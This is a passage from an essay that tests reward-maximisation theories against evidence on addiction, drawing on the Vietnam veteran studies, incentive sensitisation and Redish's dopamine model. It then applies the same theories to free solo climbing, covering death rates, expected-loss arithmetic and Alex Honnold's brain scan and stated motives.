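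Reward maximisation predicts that such payments should work, and that prompt payments should work better than late ones. Ben, who had a discount factor of 0.8, gave taking the drug a score of +2 and abstaining a score of 0. If a clinic immediately gives him a payment with a reward of 6 for refusing the drug, he refuses, because 6 is more than 2. If the payment comes seven periods later, it is worth 6 × 0.8⁷, or about 1.3, so he takes the drug. A clinic that pays at the end of the month may therefore wrongly conclude that its patients don't respond to incentives.

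*Bridging the Gap* uses results like these, along with the Vietnam study, to argue against the view of the neuroscientist Nora Volkow and her colleagues that addiction is compulsive. People who can stop for cash must have some control over what they do, but control comes in degrees. A man with a cough can often hold it in through the quiet part of a concert, and he would try harder for a hundred dollars, yet we wouldn't say he coughs because he has weighed the options and prefers coughing. Some people with addictions may likewise respond to a large incentive while having much less control than they would like.

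The payments also show that drugs compete with other rewards. This favours the maximising model over a cruder one in which an addict takes the drug whatever else is on offer, but it does less to distinguish the maximising model from its main rivals. Someone who wants to buy his daughter a bicycle will take the clinic's money whether or not he is seeking reward. On the goal theory, the payment has value because it brings him closer to buying the bicycle.

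The theories differ more in their predictions for what happens after the payments stop. If patients are reward maximisers and nothing else has changed, they should go back to the drug. In Becker and Murphy's model, recovery can be more lasting if the effects of past use have faded enough to put the person below the tipping point. On Turner's account, what patients did while they were being paid would matter, because someone who spent those months playing football might now want to keep playing. A trial could test this by paying two groups the same amount for the same time off the drug, and helping only one group take up a new activity.

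### People who keep using opioids

Doctors who treated heroin addiction in the United States found Robins's results hard to believe, because in their experience more than 90% of treated patients relapsed within a year. The few veterans who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed about as often as other American patients.

Both results can be true because the people treated in clinics are an unusual group of users. Out of 1,000 veterans, about 200 had been dependent in Vietnam, and fewer than 10 were addicted again in their first year at home. A doctor might treat a few of those 10 and see nearly all of them relapse, but would have no reason to meet the other 190 or so. Evidence from clinics therefore makes opioids look harder to quit than they are for most users, but the low relapse rate among veterans doesn't apply to the people who end up in clinics.

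Even among people with serious heroin problems, many eventually stop. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports on an Australian study that followed people with heroin dependence for 18 to 20 years. The share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% at the start to 24.4% at the end, though the later figure excludes people who had died.

Nearly all of the decline came in the first 11 years, when the share fell to about 24%, and it then stayed about level. If everyone had the same chance of stopping each year, it would have kept falling, to about 9% by year 19. The people who could stop most easily may already have done so, leaving a group who were different from the start. Or long use may have changed those who remained, which would fit the economists' model of a growing stock. Relapses might also have balanced out new recoveries, in which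 case the quarter who were using in one year needn't be the same people as the quarter who were using in the next.

People with major depression had about twice the odds of recent heroin use. For example, if 25% of people without depression were using heroin, about 39% of those with depression would be. This fits Becker and Murphy's claim that unhappiness leads people into addiction, but heroin use could also make people depressed. People who had entered residential rehabilitation were somewhat more likely to be abstinent. The number of times people had been in treatment made no clear difference, and neither did the time they had spent on maintenance therapies, which replace heroin with a safer opioid.

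Persistent users differ from others in some ways before they ever take heroin. The soldiers most likely to become addicted in Vietnam had already used opiates, usually codeine cough syrup. Opiate use was also most common among men who came from large cities, had less education and had a family history of drug use or crime. These men may have had less to lose, like Ed in the earlier example, or may have found opiates more rewarding, like Dev. Family history could reflect either, since parents pass on both genes and circumstances.

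### People who never start

Most people never take fentanyl, and the simplest explanation is that they never get a good opportunity. In the Vietnam study, cheap, pure heroin that anyone could smoke was enough to get a third of a random sample of soldiers to try it. The same seems to have happened in Australia in the 1990s, when a large supply of similar heroin spread its use from poorer young people to the middle classes. That epidemic ended after the supply fell abruptly at the end of 2000. Many people who have never tried heroin might therefore have done so in a different time or place.

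But 57% of the soldiers used no opiates at all, even in Vietnam. Turner's argument about exploration can explain a number like this without assuming that the soldiers weighed the downsides. An agent with a 0.001 chance of trying a drug each day has about a 31% chance of trying it within a year, which is close to the 34% of soldiers who used heroin. The match is partly luck, and the soldiers weren't choosing at random. Heavy drinkers were less likely to use heroin, since they already had a way to get drunk and so had less reason to look for another drug.

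The explanation also does not say why the daily chance is so low for most people. Someone who has never met a dealer may have a low chance because of where they live. For a soldier whose friends were smoking heroin in the same barracks, the chance must have depended more on what he expected from the drug or what he already cared about. If he was a reward maximiser, he should have become more willing to try heroin as he watched his friends enjoy it and stop without much trouble. If he was refusing because he didn't want to become a heroin user, their good experiences should have mattered much less.

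## Whether people pursue what they enjoy

If wanting and enjoying can change separately, someone may pursue a drug harder every year without enjoying it any more than before. A soldier in Vietnam who watched his friends take heroin could see that they enjoyed it, but not how strongly he would want it himself after a few months. People usually assume that wanting and enjoying go together, and the word "reward" encourages this because writers use it for whatever strengthens an act, whatever attracts a person and whatever feels good.

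### Electrodes in the brain

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, found that rats kept returning to the place where they had received electric current through electrodes in their brains. The rats also learned to press a lever for short bursts of current. In later experiments, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and thirst, pressed several thousand times an hour until they were exhausted. They crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and tolerated stronger shocks for the current than for food. When food and current were both available for only a short time each day, rats chose the current to the point of starvation.

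Many rats that worked to switch the current on also worked to switch it off, so their pressing may not mean that it felt wonderful. They tended to respond slowly at the start of a session, and if they had stopped pressing altogether, a free burst could quickly start them again. We would expect an animal that remembered something intensely pleasant to start readily on its own.

A few people have had similar electrodes and could describe what they felt. The psychiatrist Robert Heath let patients stimulate their own brains. One, known as B-19, reported "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth" in 1972, and pleaded for a few more bursts whenever Heath's team took the device away. In a case published in 1986, a woman who could stimulate herself at home spent entire days doing so. She neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

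B-19 seems to have wanted the current because he enjoyed it. However, the neuroscientist Redish notes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) that the stimulation Heath's patients worked hardest for was not always the most pleasant. This evidence comes from a handful of patients, in experiments that ethicists have since criticised. An electrode also excites many kinds of neuron at once, so these cases can't show what dopamine does by itself.

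### How wanting can grow without liking

Until the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge expected to confirm this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so their expressions give a rough measure of liking. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the brain regions most important for motivation. The rats stopped eating and drinking on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

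Berridge and Terry Robinson, both at the University of Michigan, built a theory of addiction on this result in 1993. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, restate it as three claims:

1. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use with breaks in between sensitises the dopamine system, so that it reacts more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it.
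2. This change lasts for months or years after the person stops.
3. Dopamine produces wanting, especially when a cue sets it off, but does not produce liking.

So the more people use a drug, the more they want it, whether or not they like it more. A former user may feel fine for months, then pass the street where they used to buy the drug and suddenly want it intensely, even though they don't expect to enjoy it much.

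Surroundings strongly affect wanting on this account. On a long flight, flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving until shortly before landing, when they will soon be able to smoke. Soldiers who came home from Vietnam left behind the places and people that might have set off their wanting, so their recovery is consistent with the theory. Robinson and Berridge never meant the theory to cover every user, since they put the share of people who become addicted after trying heroin at 25–40% and think many users never become sensitised.

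Some of the best evidence in people comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Patients without much dopamine can be apathetic towards food, yet they rate sugar and chocolate as highly as anyone else. Up to 45% of patients who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or seek out pornography. Others take far more of their dopamine medicine than their doctor prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to get it, yet they don't like the medicine any more than other patients do. Because doctors prescribed these drugs to treat a disease, a prior taste for intoxication can't easily explain the urges.

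The theory doesn't require liking to fall, although many readers thought it did, partly because a diagram in the 1993 paper showed it falling. Robinson and Berridge say there is little evidence that liking usually falls. In one study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who became addicted came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high. People often raise their dose, but this might be because they have become tolerant of the drug's unpleasant effects and so can take more.

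This is a problem for Stigler and Becker's explanation that people use more heroin because each unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. Becker and Murphy's later model can account for this better, because in it past use raises the benefit of the next dose, and that benefit need not be pleasure. But if it isn't pleasure, the claim that addicts would be unhappier without the drug needs separate evidence.

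Robinson and Berridge conclude that thirty years of research have supported their own theory. Some other researchers think addicts have too little dopamine activity, and cite scans that find fewer of one type of dopamine receptor. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause that loss, and that the same people often show unusually strong brain responses to pictures of the drug.

An animal may be able to want something that it doesn't like at all. In one experiment, researchers used light to stimulate part of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and motivation, whenever a rat came near a metal rod that gave mild shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after a touch or two, but these rats kept returning to it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine. Pairing it with cocaine had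 the opposite effect.

The rats can't have been pursuing the shocks for pleasure. They might still have been maximising reward, if the stimulation was rewarding enough to outweigh the shock. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that animals maximise pleasure than against the claim that they maximise reward.

### Whether the theory covers opioids

Most of the early evidence came from studies of cocaine and amphetamine, which raise dopamine directly. Opioids act first on opioid receptors, and in Berridge and Robinson's experiments, drugs that altered opioid signals did change rats' expressions of pleasure. Fentanyl could therefore increase liking and wanting by separate routes.

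Critics doubt that opioid addiction works through dopamine. In one study, people addicted to heroin received 50 milligrams of it in a brain scanner. They felt a euphoric high, but the scan detected no rise in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer that the patients were being treated with methadone, another opioid, and had taken their last dose only a day earlier, so tolerance might have hidden a rise. Scans of people who weren't dependent on opioids did find a rise after morphine and after remifentanil, a relative of fentanyl. The scan signal changed by only 8–9% after morphine, but the method is insensitive, and a change of that size may correspond to roughly five times as much dopamine.

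They admit that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. The heroin result also supports them in one respect, because if heroin can produce a high without a rise in dopamine, then dopamine isn't what makes the high pleasant. It is still uncertain whether dopamine causes the wanting that follows.

### Working for a dose that nobody can feel

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, tested whether people have to feel an opioid to work for it. Five volunteers who had previously injected heroin could earn one injection into the muscle each weekday by pressing a lever 3,000 times. A light flashed briefly after every 100 presses. The injection contained either a placebo or one of four doses of morphine, and its contents stayed the same for a week.

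The volunteers didn't keep working for the placebo. Four of the five kept working for the lowest dose, 3.75 milligrams, although they reported feeling no different than on the placebo. All five worked for the higher doses, but they reported liking the drug and recognising it as "dope" only at the highest dose, 30 milligrams.

Habit alone can't explain why people kept pressing, since the presses and lights were the same for the placebo. The researchers conclude that people need not feel euphoria to keep pressing. But with only five volunteers, the questionnaires might have missed a faint pleasant effect.

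A study of cocaine users makes that explanation somewhat less likely. The users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They couldn't detect the drug and said both buttons were worthless. They often insisted that they had tried the buttons equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Both results fit the view that people learn from reward, because a reward signal can strengthen an act without the person noticing the signal. They fit poorly with the claim that people maximise pleasure, and they count against the idea that people always pursue reward deliberately, since these users didn't know there was any reward to pursue. But people who take a normal dose of fentanyl do feel it, so the experiments don't show how much ordinary drug use depends on the feeling.

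### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Robinson and Berridge attribute rising desire to a brain that reacts more and more strongly to the drug. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) showed that desire could grow even if the brain's reaction to each dose never changed. Redish starts from the standard account, in which dopamine carries the prediction error, δ. A pastry stops producing an error once the customer expects it, but a drug that raises dopamine chemically would produce one every time, however well the user had predicted its effects.

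Redish adds a term, D, for this chemical surge. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out his discount for the delay before the reward arrives, the error becomes

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The "max" means that the error is the larger of the two quantities, so it can never fall below D. Suppose that a pastry and a drug each bring a reward of 10, that nothing follows either of them, and that the drug also has a D of 1. The learning rate is still 0.1.

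| Times taken | Value estimate for the pastry | Value estimate for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 23 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 107.7 |

The first column of estimates levels off at 10, the true reward. The drug's estimate passes 10 at the twenty-third dose and then rises by 0.1 with every dose, indefinitely. Without the "max", it would have levelled off at 11, as it would for a slightly more rewarding pastry.

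An agent that always chose the option with the higher estimated value would start to prefer this drug to an alternative worth 15 after 73 doses, although the drug still brought a reward of only 10. Redish disagrees here with Becker and Murphy, whose addict correctly weighs costs and benefits. Redish's addict still learns from reward but no longer maximises it, because the drug has corrupted the value estimate that guides the addict's choices.

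In the model, a large enough alternative reward can still outweigh a drug, but it has to be larger for someone with a longer history of use. Redish therefore predicts that paying people to stay off drugs should work best early on, and that experienced users should respond less to price rises.

His most distinctive prediction concerns blocking. When one cue already predicts food, a rat fails to learn about a second cue added to it, because the food is no surprise and so produces no error. If cocaine replaces the food, the rat should learn about the second cue too, because cocaine should always produce an error. If rats ignored the second cue, cocaine could not be producing an error that learning never cancels, at least not in the way the formula describes.

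Redish also cites a finding that, in trained rats, dopamine rose both at the cue for cocaine and when the cocaine arrived. The model predicts both rises, but the finding is weaker support than it seems, because cocaine raises dopamine chemically and would cause the second rise whether or not the rat learned anything from it.

Redish thinks it highly unlikely that the estimate grows without limit, since the brain tends to compensate for repeated drug use. He ran a version of the model in which dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose. All the estimates stayed finite, and the simulated addict behaved much the same way.

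The model struggles to explain the rats that preferred sweet water to cocaine, because their estimate for cocaine should have risen with each dose. Rats sometimes work harder for cocaine when it is the only thing available. But *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that when the researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward, rats worked about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. Without the wait, cocaine builds up in the body and, because it is a stimulant, makes rats press more, so effort can exaggerate how much an animal wants a stimulant.

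A learner can also go wrong when its prediction errors are accurate. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) trained programs to play Snake, a game where a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits itself. In one version, a "drug" fruit gave six times the reward of an ordinary seed but made the snake grow eight times as much, which made the rest of the game harder. Programs trained with this fruit scored worse than programs trained with a fruit that did nothing. The paper suggests that more exploration could fix the problem. People who settle into a drug habit early may likewise never find out what their lives would be like without it.

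### Wanting that changes in a moment

In Redish's model, the value estimate changes only when the user has another experience to learn from. Robinson and Berridge think wanting can rise sharply and immediately, because the brain recalculates it from the cue and the state of the body. Stress, excitement or hunger could therefore make a former user want a drug much more than they did an hour before.

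Salt-deprived rats are the clearest case. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) describes an experiment in which, before tasting the salt again, such rats approached a lever that signalled salt almost as eagerly as one that signalled sugar.

An early formula for this simply multiplied the learned reward, r, by the body's need, κ (kappa):

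wanting = κ × r

This works for a hungry animal and food, but a bigger need would make a disgusting taste more disgusting, because a negative number times a positive one is still negative. Smith and Read suggest that animals score each feature of a thing separately, weight the scores and add them up. In their example, very salty water scores 1 for supplying salt and −1 for the danger of too much salt. The first score is weighted by the rat's need for salt, and the second always has a weight of 2. If the need is 1, wanting is 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, and the rat stays away. If the need rises to 3, wanting is 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = +1, and it approaches.

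Someone's decision about drugs on a calm afternoon may be a poor guide to what they will do after an argument. A reward maximiser's choices can also depend on the state of its body, as long as the drug brings more reward in that state. But Robinson and Berridge argue that in addiction, wanting rises without a matching rise in liking.

### Relief from withdrawal

A drug can be rewarding because it removes something bad. If withdrawal puts a person at −6 and a dose brings them back to 0, the improvement is as large as a rise from 0 to 6, and a reward learner could learn as much from it. According to opponent-process theory, an older account of addiction, a drug first produces a pleasant reaction, and the body then produces an unpleasant one to restore balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, until people take the drug mainly to escape it.

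*Impact of Morphine Dependence and Withdrawal on the Reinforcing Effectiveness of Fentanyl* measured how hard rats would work for fentanyl as the number of lever presses required for each infusion increased. On the study's scale, fentanyl's maximum effect was 9 before the rats became dependent on morphine. It fell to 7.9 when they were dependent and still had morphine in their bodies, and rose to 10.4 when they were in withdrawal. So withdrawal made fentanyl more rewarding, but the rats also worked for it when they had no withdrawal to relieve.

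Some experiments suggest that animals regulate the amount of drug in their bodies much as they regulate water. Redish describes models in which a rat presses a lever for cocaine whenever the level in its body drops below a target. If each press delivers half as much, the rat has to press about twice as often to stay at the target. This is closer to Juechems and Summerfield's setpoints than to a search for the greatest possible high.

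Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but deny that this is the main problem in addiction. If it were, people who got through withdrawal would be cured, but many relapse months later. They also suggest that withdrawal can strengthen wanting directly, just as hunger makes the smell of food more attractive. The rat results fit either explanation, because a rat would press more whether it wanted relief or its craving had intensified.

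### Whether addiction is a choice

People with addictions respond to incentives, which makes it hard to say that drug use isn't a choice, even if wanting can grow this far beyond liking. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers* (Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, 2000), five male opioid users could work for morphine or for money. As the dose on offer rose, the men worked more for morphine and less for money. When the researchers raised the pay from 1 to 2 dollars for each block of work, the men worked less for the smallest dose that had previously kept them working, but no less for the largest.

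An economist would expect a small payment to compete only with a small dose. Redish would expect the same, since his model also allows people to choose a good enough alternative over the drug. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to vary how long people had used the drug while keeping the dose and the money fixed.

Drug users also have to solve new problems every day, such as finding money, locating a seller and negotiating a price. Robinson and Berridge argue from this that addiction is more than a habit, because a fixed routine could not solve such problems. The evidence also fits the view that addicts choose by the outcome they expect. But it shows only that users can plan how to get a drug, and an overpowering desire could prompt the planning.

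Persisting with something despite great hardship or expense does not by itself make it an addiction. Redish mentions the gymnast Kerri Strug, whom people admired for vaulting on an injured ankle at the 1996 Olympics. He also points out that demand for oxygen hardly falls as its price rises.

Robinson and Berridge think the argument depends on what "compulsive" means. They compare addiction to starvation, in which people dream about food and find it almost impossible to ignore. A starving person can refuse a meal, and might do so for a good enough reason, but will find it very hard to keep refusing. This differs from Aristotle's example of compulsion, in which a man carried off by the wind contributes nothing to what happens.

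Suppose a former user has one strong urge a day and a 99% chance of resisting each one. Their chance of going 100 days without relapsing is about 37%, and of going 300 days about 5%. On almost any given day they look fully in control, and they would probably respond if a clinic paid them to stay abstinent. Over a year, they will very likely relapse. Both sides could describe this person accurately and still disagree about whether to call the relapse a choice.

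Researchers also disagree about whether the urge enters the decision as one more reward. Ainslie (2008), in *Vulnerabilities to addiction must have their impact through the common currency*, argues that whatever makes people vulnerable to addiction has to act through discounted reward. He was replying to a proposal by Redish and two colleagues that addiction comes from several different faults in the brain's decision systems. On Ainslie's view, a craving changes the rewards a person weighs, but if Redish is right, some cravings distort the weighing itself, and the person's choices stop being a reliable guide to what rewards them.

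### Whether people want the feeling itself

People with addictions can want a drug without liking it, but healthy people might still ultimately want only to feel good. The philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine addresses this possibility. The machine would give a person any experiences they liked, and once inside they would believe that everything was really happening. If people want only to feel good, they should plug in. A mother who refuses because she wants to raise her children, and not just to have the experience of raising them, wants something other than a feeling.

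People could also refuse for reasons unrelated to whether the experiences are real. They might not trust the machine, or they might prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Turner's account would predict some of this, since a person's present desires are for particular friends and projects that the machine would take away. A fairer question would ask people to choose between two new lives, one real and one simulated, with neither continuing their present life and the simulated one happier.

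Even then, an answer given beforehand might not match what the person would do after trying the machine. B-19 pleaded for more current only after he had felt it. Such answers also call for caution because the cocaine users misreported which of two buttons they had been pressing, and a question about an imaginary machine is much harder.

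## Free solo climbing and the risk of death

Free soloists climb without a rope at heights where a fall would probably be fatal. Boulderers also climb without ropes, but they stay close to the ground and usually have pads below them. Some free soloists rehearse a route for months and can describe exactly what a fall would do to them, so a sudden craving doesn't explain their decision the way it might explain a heroin relapse. A fatal fall would also deprive them of every later reward, so if these climbers maximise reward, climbing without a rope has to bring them enough to justify that risk.

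### How often climbers and jumpers die

Nobody has a reliable death rate for free soloing. *Mortality in Different Mountain Sports Activities Primarily Practiced in the Summer Season* (Gatterer, Niedermeier and colleagues, 2019) reports that comparable figures are lacking even for the main branches of climbing, partly because many climbers don't register their climbs. *Climbing Accidents*, a review of earlier studies, cites estimates of the share of accidents that kill the climber ranging from under 1% to 41%. To work out a rate for free soloing, researchers would also have to count the climbs that ended safely, and most of those probably leave no record.

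*Rock Climbing Emergencies in the Austrian Alps* (Rugg, Tiefenthaler and colleagues, 2020) estimates that rock climbing of all kinds causes 0.003 to 0.007 deaths per 1,000 hours. At that rate, someone who climbed for 200 hours a year over twenty years would have a 1–3% chance of dying while climbing. Most of the climbers in the rescue records were using ropes. Climbers without a rope had 1.67 times the odds of a severe or fatal injury, but this ratio probably understates the danger of free soloing, because the ropeless group included boulderers and people who had only got stuck. The paper notes that a fall without a rope almost always causes severe or fatal injuries.

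Researchers have better figures for BASE jumping, parachuting from fixed objects such as cliffs. *BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley* (Brodmann Maeder, Andenmatten and colleagues, 2023) reports 39 deaths over ten years at a famous site in Switzerland. The sport's Swiss association estimated that people made between 5,000 and 20,000 jumps there a year, so between one jump in 5,100 and one in 1,300 was fatal. Skydiving from aircraft is far safer. *The ground is the limit* reports 26 deaths in about 2.1 million jumps in the Netherlands, or one in 81,000.

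### What a small risk costs a maximiser

Suppose a climber has 50 years left to live and a free solo carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death (both numbers are invented). The expected loss is 50 × 1/10,000 = 0.005 years, or about 1.8 days. A maximiser should do the climb if it brings more reward than 1.8 ordinary days would. If the climber could do the same route with a rope, climbing without one has to add that much reward.

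With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the next 50 years count as about 18 undiscounted years, which lowers the expected loss further, to about 16 hours.

The same calculation gives a price for the other sports. The figures for the two Himalayan peaks come from Gatterer and colleagues and cover climbers who went above base camp between 1970 and 2010.

| Activity | Chance of death | Expected loss with 50 years left |
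|---|---|---|
| One skydive in the Netherlands | 1 in 81,000 | 5 hours |
| The invented free solo | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 days |
| One BASE jump at Lauterbrunnen | 1 in 5,100 to 1 in 1,300 | 4 to 14 days |
| One attempt on Everest | 1 in 64 | 9 months |
| One attempt on Annapurna I | 1 in 22 | 2 years 3 months |

Together, a thousand of the invented free solos carry about a 9.5% chance of death, an average loss of 4.8 years of life. A maximiser could still accept that risk if each climb were worth two ordinary days, because the thousand would then be worth about 5.2 years, after allowing for the chance of dying before the last one.

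So the choice to free solo is compatible with reward maximisation if the climb is rewarding enough to offset the risk of death. It's easy to believe that a free solo is at least as rewarding as two good days, but harder to believe that an attempt on Everest is at least as rewarding as nine good months, especially as much of the attempt is unpleasant.

### What climbers get in return

In *Because It Is There*, Loewenstein (1999) asks whether economists' theory of utility can explain mountaineering. The title is George Mallory's answer when asked why he wanted to climb Everest, where he died in 1924. As Greenbook, a trade site for market researchers, summarises the problem, mountaineers put up with extreme cold, hunger, exhaustion and altitude sickness, and risk frostbite and snow-blindness, so they cannot be climbing for physical pleasure or the benefits of wealth. Loewenstein considers other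 motives, including mastery, the completion of goals and the search for meaning. A maximising theory can accommodate all of these, but some require bigger changes to it than others.

Mastery is the easiest motive to reconcile with reward maximisation. If people find it rewarding to get better at something difficult, a maximiser will look for difficult climbs. But this explains climbing better than it explains climbing without a rope, because a roped climber can attempt moves they expect to fail. Alex Honnold, the best-known free soloist, says in Huberman Lab's *How to Set & Achieve Massive Goals* that his favourite moments come when he completes a move he was sure he would miss. He has these moments on a rope, and he doesn't want surprises when he is soloing.

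If completing a goal is rewarding, the value of carrying on depends on how much of the climb is left. Suppose that reaching a summit is worth 20 ordinary days, and that each half of the ascent carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, an expected loss of 18 days. The whole ascent carries an expected loss of about 36 days, so a reward maximiser wouldn't start it. But a maximiser who was already halfway up would face an expected loss of only 18 days and should carry on, if we ignore the dangers of the descent. Continuing near a summit therefore doesn't show that a climber has stopped weighing the risks.

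*Motivational orientation and risk taking in elite winter climbers* reports that the climbers' primary motive was achieving goals. Walton College's *Why do consumers risk their lives to climb mountains* describes research in which climbers' satisfaction came less from reaching the summit than from preparing well, handling danger skilfully, and belonging to a community. These findings may be compatible, since a climber's goal might be to complete the whole climb well and return safely.

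Meaning is the hardest to fit into the theory. The formula for G adds up the rewards of separate moments, whereas a climb might matter to someone because of its place in their whole life. The theory can still explain the climb if remembering it is rewarding for years afterwards. But if a person chose a miserable climb knowing that they would forget it the next day, that would be evidence against the theory.

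### Thrills and control

Psychologists have usually explained dangerous sports by sensation seeking, the desire for new and intense experiences. In *Great expectations*, Barlow, Woodman and Hardy (2013) developed a questionnaire that separates this motive from emotion regulation (managing one's own feelings) and agency (a sense of control over one's actions). Skydivers' motives were strongly associated with sensation seeking, while mountaineers' were associated with emotion regulation and agency. Barlow and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating risk takers as a single group of sensation seekers.

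A skydiver who wants a thrill loses nothing from a more reliable parachute, provided that the fall feels the same. But a person who wants to feel in control may need a danger that depends on their own actions, and a rope removes much of that danger. A maximiser whose reward depends on feeling in control could therefore have a good reason to climb without a rope. *A Plea for Risk*, a philosophy paper, makes the related argument that the risks of mountaineering can be part of what justifies it.

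But mountaineers generally use ropes, so their answers may not apply to free soloists. People can also be wrong about their own motives, which is one reason Honnold's brain has attracted so much interest.

### Alex Honnold's brain scan

Nautilus' *The Strange Brain of the World's Greatest Solo Climber* (2016) describes how the neuroscientist Jane Joseph scanned Honnold's brain in March 2016 to study his amygdala, which helps the brain detect and respond to threats. The scanner detected brain activity from changes in blood flow. Honnold saw about 200 pictures meant to disturb or excite him, including some of mutilated corpses. He then played a game in which he could win up to 22 dollars by pressing a button quickly. Joseph compared him with one other male rock climber of about the same age who also scored high on sensation seeking.

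Both men found the tasks dull, but the other climber's amygdala responded strongly to the pictures, while Honnold's didn't respond. During the money game, several parts of the other climber's brain became active, but in Honnold only the regions that process vision did. When Joseph loosened her statistical threshold, she found a single active point in Honnold's amygdala, which she couldn't distinguish from error.

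Joseph thinks Honnold may feel no fear on the rock either. But she calls the scan an "observation", and says the most likely explanation for the result is that her tasks were too weak to affect him. He was also compared with only one other person, so it is hard to say how unusual he is. Among a hundred climbers, a few others might have shown the same lack of response.

The scan can't show whether a calm brain led Honnold to free soloing or free soloing calmed his brain. He had been free soloing for more than ten years by the time he was scanned. On his first big solo, at 19, he was badly frightened and gripped the holds much harder than he needed to. He then soloed about a hundred easy pitches (sections of a climb, each about a rope's length) for every hard one, and his anxiety gradually faded. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies responses to threat, suspects that Honnold started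 out less reactive than most people and that practice increased the difference.

The money game seems more relevant to reward maximisation than the pictures. If Honnold gets little from ordinary rewards, then losing 1.8 ordinary days matters little to him, and a climb he does find rewarding could easily be worth it. Joseph says the result fits the idea that sensation seekers need powerful stimuli to find an experience rewarding. However, 22 dollars may not mean much to Honnold, who has appeared in advertisements for a bank and a car company.

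Honnold scored about twice as high on sensation seeking as the average person, yet he has always avoided alcohol and drugs and doesn't drink coffee. In Popular Science's *What happens in the minds of free climbers*, Joseph describes him as a "super-sensation seeker" who is also conscientious. High sensation seeking evidently doesn't determine which risks a person will take.

Although he is conscientious, he also scored high on two measures of impulsiveness, which surprised Joseph. In 2010, when a relationship was going badly, he soloed a 1,000-foot wall in Nevada that he had climbed only once before, years earlier and with a rope. This looks more like emotion regulation than a careful comparison of rewards, although relief from distress is also a reward. It also suggests that the 1.8 days could be a poor guide to what a climber does when upset.

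### What Honnold says he wants

In a 2015 National Geographic interview, *What Was Ropeless Climber Alex Honnold’s Closest Call?*, Honnold lists enjoyment, beauty, curiosity about what he can do, and perfectionism among his reasons for climbing. He also jokes that his brain chemistry may be addicted to the feeling. He told Nautilus that the point of soloing is to get into a position that makes him feel like a hero.

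He doesn't always get that feeling. After soloing three difficult routes in one day, he wrote that people might expect him to feel euphoria, but that he seemed to experience the opposite. Someone who keeps climbing after it stops feeling good resembles a drug user who still wants the drug after they have stopped liking it. But one disappointing day is weak evidence that he is like this, and he might still have been glad to have done the climbs.

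Free soloists can also gain fame and money. In 2017 Honnold became the first person to free solo El Capitan, a cliff almost 3,000 feet high in Yosemite National Park, while a crew filmed him. He says he would have wanted to climb it "even if no one else in the world existed", but he also knew that a successful film would help his career. The crew's presence put pressure on him, and when he turned back on an earlier attempt, he found it embarrassing to fail in front of everyone. But he didn't feel ready, and the prospect of recognition wasn't enough to keep him climbing.

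On 25 January 2026, Alex Honnold free soloed Taipei 101, a 508-metre skyscraper in Taiwan, in just over an hour and a half, live on Netflix. Hashmi (2026), in *Alex Honnold climbed Taipei 101 live on Netflix for ‘embarrassingly low’ pay*, reports that the broadcast ran with a slight delay in case he fell. The Independent's *Alex Honnold says he was paid an ‘embarrassing amount’ for Taipei 101* cites a New York Times report that his fee was in the mid-six figures. He said the fee was for the spectacle, and that he would have climbed the building for nothing if its owners had let him.

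The climber's fee can't tell us much about how he values his life, although economists sometimes use the extra pay for dangerous work to estimate this. Suppose the fee was 500,000 dollars and the chance of death was 1 in 10,000. If the money persuaded him, we could conclude only that he values the rest of his life at less than 5 billion dollars. If he would have done it for nothing, we learn even less from the fee. His early solos are better evidence that he doesn't need an audience, because he was doing them long before he was famous.

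### Whether climbers underestimate the risk

A climber with ordinary rewards might also free solo because they think a fall is very unlikely. Honnold told National Geographic that what he does has very serious consequences but isn't particularly risky, because he prepares thoroughly. By the time he soloed El Capitan, he had memorised every detail of the hardest third of the route. *A Plea for Risk* notes that mountaineers often think outsiders overestimate the danger.

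They may be right, but a climber's own record can't settle it. If each climb carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, a climber has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand of them. So a thousand safe solos can't rule out that each one shortens life expectancy by 18 days rather than 1.8. Also, only climbers who have survived free soloing can tell us that it is safe. John Bachar, one of Honnold's heroes, free soloed for decades and then died in 2009, at 52, on what Hard Climbs calls a moderate route.

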